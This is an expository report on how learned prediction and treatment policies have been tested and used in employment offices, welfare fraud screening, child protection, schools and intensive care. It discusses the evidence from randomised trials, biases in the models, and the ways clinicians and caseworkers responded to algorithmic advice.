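Their decision tree of depth two beat random assignment by an estimated $98 a quarter. When calculated with the true assignment chances, the advantage was $81, with a standard error of $28. A much more flexible method did no better, at $80. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the hidden factor was the county, which the other recorded facts partly reflect. A hidden factor such as a caseworker's impression of someone's motivation may not be reflected in the file at all.

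### What Swiss and Flemish records suggest

*Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, 2017) studied 85,198 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Of these, 12,998 attended a job search programme, typically a three-week course on finding and applying for jobs. Over the next six months, participants worked an average of 0.73 months less than non-participants. The participants had better prospects to begin with, with higher past earnings and steadier work, whereas hospital patients who get strong treatments tend to have worse prospects than other patients. When the study adjusted for the differences between participants and non-participants, the estimated loss grew to 0.82 months.

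Knaus and colleagues then searched 1,268 variables for differences in the effect. Such a search can easily mislead, since 50 independent tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of producing at least one false discovery. They therefore used half the data to find variables that mattered and the other half to measure the effects, and repeated this for 30 random splits.

The loss was smaller for people with poor prospects, who have less to lose by interrupting their job search. It was about eight days smaller for unskilled workers than for everyone else. Caseworkers had therefore favoured the people whom the courses set back most. Knaus and colleagues conclude that simple rules could improve the allocation at almost no extra cost. But since participants lost an average of 1.1 months of work over 31 months, sending fewer people on the courses might help more than choosing participants better.

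#### Three programmes in Flanders

Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, compared several programmes in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. For 30 months after a programme began, they followed people who had lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Vocational training of less than six months added an average of 3.4 months of work, and longer vocational training added one month. Orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation, reduced work by 1.4 months.

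The researchers had to leave out several other programmes. Intensive counselling failed a placebo test, a kind of negative control. Almost everyone who took Dutch lessons was a foreigner with limited Dutch, so there were too few similar people without lessons to compare them with. On-the-job training went to people who had already found a job. The records therefore cannot show whether any of these programmes would have been a better choice.

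Cockx and colleagues then simulated other ways of filling the same places, which were enough for about 6% of job seekers. The changes below apply only to the people who would be reassigned:

| Allocation | Time in work | Time unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| Priority to those with the most past unemployment | +6.6% | −2.5% |
| Priority to those with the largest estimated gain | +13.6% | −6.3% |
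| Repeated swaps between pairs of people | +19.3% | −8.0% |
| Decision tree of depth three | +15.0% | −4.2% |
| Decision tree of depth four | +14.6% | −6.7% |

The caseworkers did about as well as random assignment. One likely reason is that the employment service judged them by the share of participants who found work, as in the invented office. Giving priority to people with more past unemployment, a rough measure of risk, achieved about half the employment gain of giving priority to those with the largest estimated gains. The programmes helped recent immigrants most, many of whom had little past unemployment on record because they had only just entered the Belgian labour market.

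These gains are probably overestimated, because the algorithm selected for high estimates. Most of the benefit also goes to a few people. Across all job seekers, the best allocation raised average time in work only from 16.1 to 16.4 months out of 30.

Without a limit on places, the average rose to 19.4 months, because the algorithm assigned 97% of people to short vocational training. Cockx and colleagues had no data on costs, so they could not say whether this would be worthwhile. They also assumed that one person's training does not affect anyone else's chances of finding work. If trained job seekers take jobs that others would have got, the total gain will be smaller.

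#### A simple rule that few offices could adopt

The tree of depth three assigns no programme to anyone aged 28 or younger. People over 28 who were born in Eastern EU countries get short vocational training if they have worked in Belgium for at most nine of the last 24 months, and longer training if they have worked more. People over 28 who were born elsewhere get orientation training if they speak no Dutch, and no programme otherwise.

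This policy uses age and country of birth to decide who gets a public service, which may be illegal and would certainly be controversial. Kitagawa and Tetenov left age, race and gender out of their policies for this reason. Because the tree is simple, the public can at least see whom it favours and object, while a more complicated algorithm might favour the same people without anyone noticing. If an office barred the use of age and country of birth, researchers would have to estimate the gain again, and it would probably be smaller.

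### The Swiss targeting trial

In 2005 the Swiss government tested a targeting system in 21 employment offices. Behncke and colleagues randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers in each office access to it. They randomised caseworkers rather than job seekers because a caseworker who saw predictions for some clients might have applied them to others. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* reports a total of 35,390 job seekers.

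The system had learned from the records of 460,442 people who registered between 2001 and 2003. For each client, it predicted the months of stable employment over the next year under each type of programme, and updated the predictions every two weeks. For one client, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job search or personality course. It marked the statistically best options in green, which for this client were no programme and the computer course. The researchers advised caseworkers to choose a green option, with a slight preference for the one with the highest prediction, but left the decision to them.

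Caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of the job seekers for whom they were available, and 21 of the 142 active caseworkers with access never looked at any. Behncke and colleagues also computed predictions for the control group without showing them to anyone, so they could measure how often decisions would have matched the advice by coincidence:

| | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
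|---|---|---|
| Chose the top recommendation within 90 days | 12% | 12% |
| Chose any of the best options within 90 days | 29% | 29% |

These figures leave out Geneva, where caseworkers almost completely ignored the system. Wider definitions of following the advice gave similar results. Behncke and colleagues found no clear effect on employment either, which is unsurprising because the system had not changed who got which programme.

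### Bad predictions or unused ones?

The null result is evidence against giving caseworkers optional advice in this form, but it reveals almost nothing about the predictions, because a trial can't show whether advice is good if nobody follows it. In Dane County, by contrast, judges moved modestly towards the recommendations.

Caseworkers had several reasons to ignore the system. They had no incentive to follow it and only a one-hour introduction to it, and some may have seen it as a threat to their independence. Many also had different goals. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, only about 25% of Swiss caseworkers named rapid re-employment as their main aim, although the law gives it priority. About 40% named improving the client's personal situation, which the system did not try to predict.

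The system also ignored costs, so following its recommendations fully in the Bern region would have required far more programme places. Its top recommendation was a programme for 90% of job seekers there, but only about 35% got one during the study. Bern had seven options, including no programme, so random picks would have been a programme for 86% of people. Some of the system's recommendations may reflect chance errors in the estimates, though the similarity between 90% and 86% doesn't prove that the predictions were poor.

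Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the advice during a pilot, so that researchers can learn whether the advice works. This would test the predictions better but also expose job seekers to any mistakes in them. A Michigan pilot for people on welfare avoided the problem of unused advice by comparing targeted referrals with random ones. According to Behncke and colleagues, an evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment cost-effectively. That pilot is more direct evidence that targeting can help, although doing better than random referrals does not show that a system would do better than caseworkers who choose well.

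## What happened when child protection and welfare offices put learned scores to use?

Three other public services learned more from using predictions than the Swiss employment offices did. Amsterdam let a model pick welfare applications for investigation but stopped within months because the city could not rule out discrimination. In Colorado, child protection workers who could see a risk score made better choices about which families to visit, and fewer of the children received hospital treatment for injuries. Wisconsin's schools got accurate warnings about which pupils were likely to drop out, but the warnings had little detectable effect on graduation.

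### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began building Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected the model to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

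Amsterdam was unusually open about its welfare fraud project. It gave the model and its documentation to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' files, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

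#### What the model learned from

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If investigators had been more suspicious of some groups, the model could learn to flag applicants from those groups more often.

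The people in these records also differed from the people the model would screen. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose a model flags half of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't, which is roughly how Amsterdam's first version performed. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 400, of which 250 deserve it. If only 70 deserve investigation, it flags 314, of which 35 deserve it. A threshold that seems reasonable in the training data can therefore flag far too many people in practice.

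#### A correction that worked on paper

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality.

Whether a model is fair depends on how one measures fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

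| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The measures conflict because, in these data, investigators judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating and about 47% of Dutch ones. When such rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot produce equal results for both groups on every measure. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

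To do this, it reweighted the training data. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. Giving each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes each group count as about 50 investigation-worthy applicants. Among the rest, the 60 Western applicants get a weight of 0.83 and the 40 non-Western applicants get 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on facts that correlate with nationality.

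On past applications, the correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between parents and everyone else, a gap the city had not checked. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics, better detection than by staff, and fewer needless investigations.

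#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and according to Lighthouse Reports it was hardly any better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

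Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile, and the pilot's design makes it difficult to decide between them. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

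The accounts disagree less about bias than they appear to. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of them overall, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in ten. The pilot was therefore too small to show whether the model discriminated against women. The project's manager acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

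The excess of flags was probably fixable. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, as one would expect when so many cases in the training data were worth investigating. It found it harder to explain why the bias reversed. The tests on past applications had shown that the correction worked for those applicants, but not that it would work for the next group.

#### The decision to stop

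In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside consultants. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had told the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would have applied even if the model had worked well.

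Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair, because caseworkers resumed the screening, and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Groot Wassink later announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, in a letter to the council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). Random checks would also provide better training data, because they show how often people whom nobody suspects have made mistakes.

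### Predicting what the agency will do

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. Staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator (*screen in* the call) or not (*screen it out*). Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gives its staff a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Staff do not have to follow the score, but they screen in the highest-scoring calls by default (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*).

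The tool predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. Nobody records all abuse and neglect, so the developers used removal as a stand-in for serious harm. But removal also depends on decisions by the agency and the courts, and on somebody reporting and investigating the family first.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 reported children, 100 of them in serious danger. The agency investigates 60% of reports in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, regardless of danger, and removes half of the endangered children it finds. It therefore removes 30 children from the first neighbourhood and 15 from the second. A model trained on these records rates children in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to be removed. That prediction will be right on other records from the same agency, even though the danger is the same in both places. If the agency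 then uses the scores to investigate the first neighbourhood even more, the next set of records will seem to confirm them.

This is related to the selective labels problem in bail, but here the agency's actions also create the outcome. More records from the same agency cannot reveal the fault, so researchers need a measure of harm from outside the agency, such as hospital records.

#### When the scores were wrong

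In Allegheny County, a software fault caused the system to miscalculate facts about the family's history for some calls and show staff the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, to test whether staff followed the wrong ones. Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

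Staff could do this because they had other information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that they could look up the correct family history in the agency's data systems. If the county had automated the decision, nobody would have been able to notice the discrepancy.

The finding is encouraging, but it applies to errors that workers can spot from a family's history. A worker who sees a high score beside an uneventful history has a reason to doubt the score. But if the score is too high because the agency used to investigate families like this one too often, the history will also be long and will seem to support the score. The study measured whether staff departed from wrong scores, not whether children were safer.

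### A trial in which the score helped

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county and measured harm with hospital records. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each call. A computer randomly selected half of the households, and the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in those households but no scores for the rest. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

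The score came from about 500,000 earlier reports in Colorado and, like Allegheny's, predicted removal within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which workers could already look up. It did not use race or anything about the new allegation. Given a child who was later removed and one who was not, the model gives the removed child the higher score 76% of the time.

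Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits that often go with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the first report:

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency and other urgent visits, per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits involving substance use or exposure, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
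| Visits with confirmed maltreatment, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Index of six kinds of visit | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on that index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

#### How strong is the result?

This is the most direct evidence in the welfare cases that a learned score can help people. The researchers randomised access to the score, registered in advance which kinds of hospital visit they would measure, and used outcomes that the agency did not control. All six kinds of visit fell. A temporary fault kept workers from seeing the score for 11% of the children assigned to it. These children fared about the same as the control group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement.

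The size of the effect is much less certain. The fall in injuries is just short of significance at the usual 5% level, and the change in the index is only just significant. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit beforehand but not how to combine them, though other ways of combining them gave similar results. They had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

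The estimated effect is also large given that the county investigated about 30% of calls in both groups. If the whole gain came from investigating different families, an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations across all the children would require an average improvement of about 0.17 among those investigated. For comparison, children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than other children. Better-chosen investigations could produce a benefit of 0.17, but the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

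The study is part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The county is 92% white. Its workers decide in teams, which may have helped them use the score well, so an agency where one person decides alone might get a different result.

#### Better choices without following the score

Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available, but they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score in either group, so anyone who measured only whether workers followed the score would have concluded that the tool had failed.

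Random assignment shows that their choices still improved. The children in the two groups were alike on average before the decision, and most of those screened out got neither an investigation nor other help. If the screened-out children did better in the group with scores, workers must have been better at recognising who was safe. Later harm to these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in that group, though the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.1. The families that workers with scores chose to investigate were also more often in trouble. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the children in these cases, compared with 6% in the control group.

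Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score wrote more often about other children in the home, custody, and how the new report compared with earlier ones. The gains were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. Text analysis cannot prove what caused the improvement, and merely being reminded of the family's history may also have helped.

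The score also measures risk, not how much another visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been through an investigation in the previous year. The new allegation might matter more than the score, and in some cases the law required workers to act on it regardless. For example, a child with no history might need an immediate visit after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, and a minor complaint might not require one even if the child had a long history.

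The researchers estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the estimated results were no better than those of workers with the score, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that workers with the score did better than the algorithm. But if the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

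#### Racial gaps

The score did not increase racial gaps, and it may have reduced them. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children. Workers with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the lower rate of investigation put these Black children at greater risk, although they had too little data to be sure.

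Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. With 23 children, even a simple percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the margin is wider here because siblings usually share a decision. The average reduction for Black children across all levels of risk was 13 points, also with a wide margin of error. Gaps in hospital-measured harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. According to Grimon and Mills, before-and-after studies of similar tools also found smaller racial gaps in the agencies' decisions, with less clear effects on children's welfare.

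Off-policy evaluation could not have predicted this benefit, because these workers improved their decisions without following the score. In the hospital records, children with higher scores also had more visits linked to maltreatment, in every main demographic group. The score therefore reflected real danger to some extent, even though it had been learned from the agency's own decisions.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

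Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are unlikely to finish high school, so that schools can help them in time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data. Its predictions were good, and the pupils it rated high-risk dropped out more often than the others.

The researchers tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories, since these pupils are nearly alike but their schools see different labels. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data are also consistent with no effect. An increase of a few per cent would be worthwhile for a cheap system, so the study does not show that the system is useless.

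Part of the explanation may be that a school that learns a pupil is at risk still needs a tutor, a counsellor or some other help that works. A test of predictive accuracy does not measure whether the school has that help.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores, arguing that the state could target help just as efficiently using only facts about pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district. If 30 of every 100 pupils drop out at one school and 3 of every 100 at another, offering extra help to everyone at the first school reaches most of the pupils who need it, without an algorithm labelling any child a likely dropout. The researchers argue that targeting by surroundings would be just as efficient even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and the help worked. An accuracy test compares the predictions with what happened to the pupils,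 so it cannot show whether a much simpler policy would have done as much good.

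## What should be tested before a learned rule is put to use?

Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on its welfare model before a live pilot exposed its problems, and sepsis researchers have spent years on policies that no trial has tested. Cheaper tests could have exposed some of the faults earlier, so it makes sense to start with tests that cost little and put nobody at risk. Of the tests below, the first six need only records, the seventh uses live cases without affecting them, and the eighth can use simulated patients.

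| Test | What it can catch | What it cannot catch | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the ideal trial | Vague actions, no fair comparison group | Whether the records can imitate that trial | Nobody can say who is eligible, what staff would do, or when follow-up starts |
| 2. Audit timing and outcomes | Effects recorded before causes, outcomes that the agency itself creates | Missing facts | The gain depends on the length of the time steps |
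| 3. Check overlap and effective sample size | Policies that almost nobody followed | Confounding | A few people carry most of the weight |
| 4. Run negative controls and bounds | Some hidden confounding | Hidden facts that do not affect the control | A false effect appears, or plausible hidden facts could erase the gain |
| 5. Reproduce a known trial | Bad data or methods | Errors specific to the new policy | The records contradict the trial and nobody can explain why |
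| 6. Test at other sites | Local habits and coding | Confounding common to all sites | The gain appears only where the policy was learned |
| 7. Run in shadow mode | Faults in live data, dangerous advice | How staff will respond | Live results differ from offline ones, or experts find unsafe advice |
| 8. Test people using the tool | Misplaced trust, confusing displays | Effects on real patients or clients | People decide worse with the tool than without it |
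| 9. Run a randomised trial | Harm or lack of benefit | Rare harms, later changes | The results cross a limit for harm set in advance |
| 10. Monitor after release | Faults that develop over time | Slow harm, if nobody goes without the tool | People with the tool do worse than a random group without it |

If a policy fails a test, developers can sometimes fix the fault. They should then repeat the earlier tests, because the fix has changed the policy.

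### Writing down the trial

*Target trial emulation* means describing the randomised trial one would run if one could, and then imitating each part of it with records. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, demonstrate it with albumin, a protein that doctors sometimes add to the salt solutions they give sepsis patients. Their trial would have these parts:

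- **Patients:** adults with sepsis in intensive care.
- **Treatment:** salt solutions plus albumin in the first 24 hours.
- **Comparison:** salt solutions alone in the same period.
- **Outcome:** death within 28 days.
- **Start of follow-up:** the first dose of salt solution.

One Boston hospital's records included 18,421 such patients, 3,559 of whom got albumin. The albumin patients were sicker in some ways, with 80% on vasopressors compared with 42% of the others, so the analysis still had to adjust for confounding. Writing down the trial prevents some mistakes about timing but does not remove confounding.

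Suppose a useless drug is given on the second day of a hospital stay. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die on the first day. Doctors give the drug to half of the 900 survivors, and 10% of each half die later. The treated group then has 45 deaths among 450 patients (10%). The untreated group has 145 deaths among 550 (26%), because it includes the 100 who died on the first day. Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*, since the treated patients could not have died before they got the drug.

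Doutreligne and colleagues found the same pattern in real records. Albumin looked markedly more effective when they allowed more than 24 hours for it to start. One remedy is to copy each patient's record into both groups, remove a copy when the patient's treatment stops following that group's plan, and weight the remaining copies to correct for the removals.

For policies that make repeated decisions, *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* recommends defining eligibility, treatment options and outcomes afresh at each decision, using only what the records contained by then. An audit should check the actual times of readings and treatments in a sample of cases, because grouping records into fixed time steps can hide the order of events.

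### How many matching records are enough?

There is no accepted minimum for the effective sample size, so developers should set one before they see any estimates. They can do this by calculating how precise the result would be if that many people had actually followed the policy. The effective sample in the Korean stroke study was 94 patients. With a death rate of 25%, that would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 patients.

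Before calculating bounds, developers should also ask doctors, judges or caseworkers which unrecorded facts affect their decisions, and by how much. Otherwise developers may be tempted to choose whatever value of Γ preserves the result.

### Reproducing a trial whose answer is known

Doutreligne and colleagues checked their methods against trials of albumin in sepsis, which had already found no clear effect on 28-day mortality (pooled odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.08). Their estimates were badly wrong when they adjusted only for social and demographic facts or left out laboratory and other biological measurements. Leaving out other drugs made little difference. A doubly robust method with flexible models came closest to the trial results.

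This test can expose a bad dataset or method, but passing it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers knew the answer in advance, and two errors in opposite directions can produce a result near zero. A correct average effect doesn't show that the estimates for different kinds of patients are correct, and a learned policy gets its advantage from the differences between patients. Doutreligne and colleagues also estimated that albumin helps patients who are over 60, male or in septic shock. One trial supports the finding for shock, but matching the average result does not validate the findings for age and sex.

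In *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,105 patients to emulate a trial. They estimated that starting vasopressin within six hours would lower 30-day mortality in intensive care from 19.3% to 18.5%, a relative risk of 0.95. The pooled relative risk from the randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs is the same, so the size of the effect is believable.

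The emulation's interval seems too narrow. It runs from 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 1.04 for the trials, and corresponds to a fall of about 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. A randomised trial of the same 3,105 patients would have had a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. The narrowness probably comes largely from the statistical model's assumptions, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that they are wrong. A team that uses a known trial as a check should therefore compare the intervals as well as the estimates.

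### Other hospitals and live data

Testing at other sites is most useful when researchers haven't already used those sites' data. Sepsis researchers often learn rules from the records of the same Boston hospital and test them on the same database of American intensive care units. The AI Clinician's developers did so in 2018, and *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used later Boston records and the same American database. After years of working with these data, researchers know a good deal about what works on them. Testing on a second database also can't reveal a bias that both databases share, such as doctors' tendency to give stronger drugs to sicker patients.

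Shadow mode tests the software that will actually run. The PRECISE trial at Emory Healthcare in Georgia shows why this matters. Its algorithm uses five vital signs to sort sepsis patients into four groups. Earlier analyses suggested that patients in Group D are more likely to survive if they get balanced salt solutions instead of ordinary saline. When a doctor orders saline for a Group D patient, an alert suggests switching to a balanced solution.

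*Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first ran the algorithm silently and compared its results for 25 patients with calculations made outside the hospital's system. Four patients had missing vital signs, which the system had replaced with zeros. In the algorithm's units, a systolic blood pressure of zero is five standard deviations below average. Low blood pressure is a mark of Group D, so a missing reading could have put a patient in the wrong group.

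The team changed the rules to exclude patients with missing readings, and the next 25 cases all matched. But 25 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to 11%, so a longer silent run would have been better. Comparing two calculations also can't show that the advice is good, so experts have to review the advice without knowing whether it came from the algorithm or a doctor. The AI Clinician team planned a small shadow study, XP1, but has not published its results.

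### Doctors with advice in front of them

Nobody can tell from records how staff will respond to a tool they have never seen. Three experiments with sepsis advice suggest that doctors follow such advice only partly.

#### Taking half of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how they would treat four patients from real records. Each clinician saw one case without advice and three with recommendations from the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done.

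When the clinicians could see the system's advice, they chose exactly what it recommended about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they could not. With only 24 decisions in each condition, that is a difference of about two decisions. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it was explained, but they did not follow it more often.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice. Twelve "negotiated", the researchers' term for accepting one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another. For example, a clinician might give the recommended fluid but wait two hours before starting the vasopressor. The resulting treatment follows neither the doctors' usual policy nor the learned one, so an off-policy estimate for either would not apply to it.

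#### Deliberately unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and saw a recommendation for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe by using extreme doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other doctors in a pilot agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

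The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they said they would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

These figures are less reassuring for a system that is usually right. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop about eight of them, along with nearly 290 safe ones. They might also become less alert, since unsafe advice would be far rarer than in the experiment. Errors subtler than an extreme dose are probably harder to spot. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, so a hospital should not count on explanations to reveal errors.

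#### Bad advice that did no harm

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the three experiments in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a learned system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system did 2.97 points better than the doctors overall (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, it did 1.43 points worse, though the interval includes zero (−4.21 to 1.83). A system can therefore have a good overall estimate even if it does badly in the cases where doctors most want help.

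They then gave difficult cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand without seeing the system's advice. Each physician made one decision unaided and the rest with one of three kinds of advice:

| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
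| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a treatment next to it on the grid of doses, often a better one. Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with the system made the physicians reconsider.

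This system did not make difficult decisions worse, although anyone judging it by its advice alone would have expected it to. Festor and colleagues also mention the opposite case, an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but worsened outcomes in use. An experiment like this one uses expert ratings of written cases in place of patients' survival, so it can rule a tool out or improve its design, but it can't show that the tool saves lives.

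### From 16 patients to a randomised trial

The best example of testing a rule learned from records on patients comes from diabetes. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had tested a policy on people. These three concerned deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery, and insulin doses.

In the insulin study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. Their program has a model that predicts a patient's blood sugar and a policy that learns doses by trying them on that model. The policy also learns to imitate doctors, which keeps its doses within the usual range. They tested it in stages:

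1. For 40 past patients, they compared its doses with those that an expert panel considered right. It was off by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. For 45 patients at another hospital, experts who did not know which plan was which preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time.
3. For 20 current patients, specialists judged its advice at the bedside, and accepted about 70% of it at first.
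4. In a five-day trial, 16 patients received doses based on its advice, with a doctor free to overrule it.

Average blood sugar in the trial fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and the patients, who were in hospital because their blood sugar was too high, would probably have improved under any competent doctor. The trial also had only 16 patients, so it could easily have had no severe episodes even if the true rate were as high as about one patient in six.

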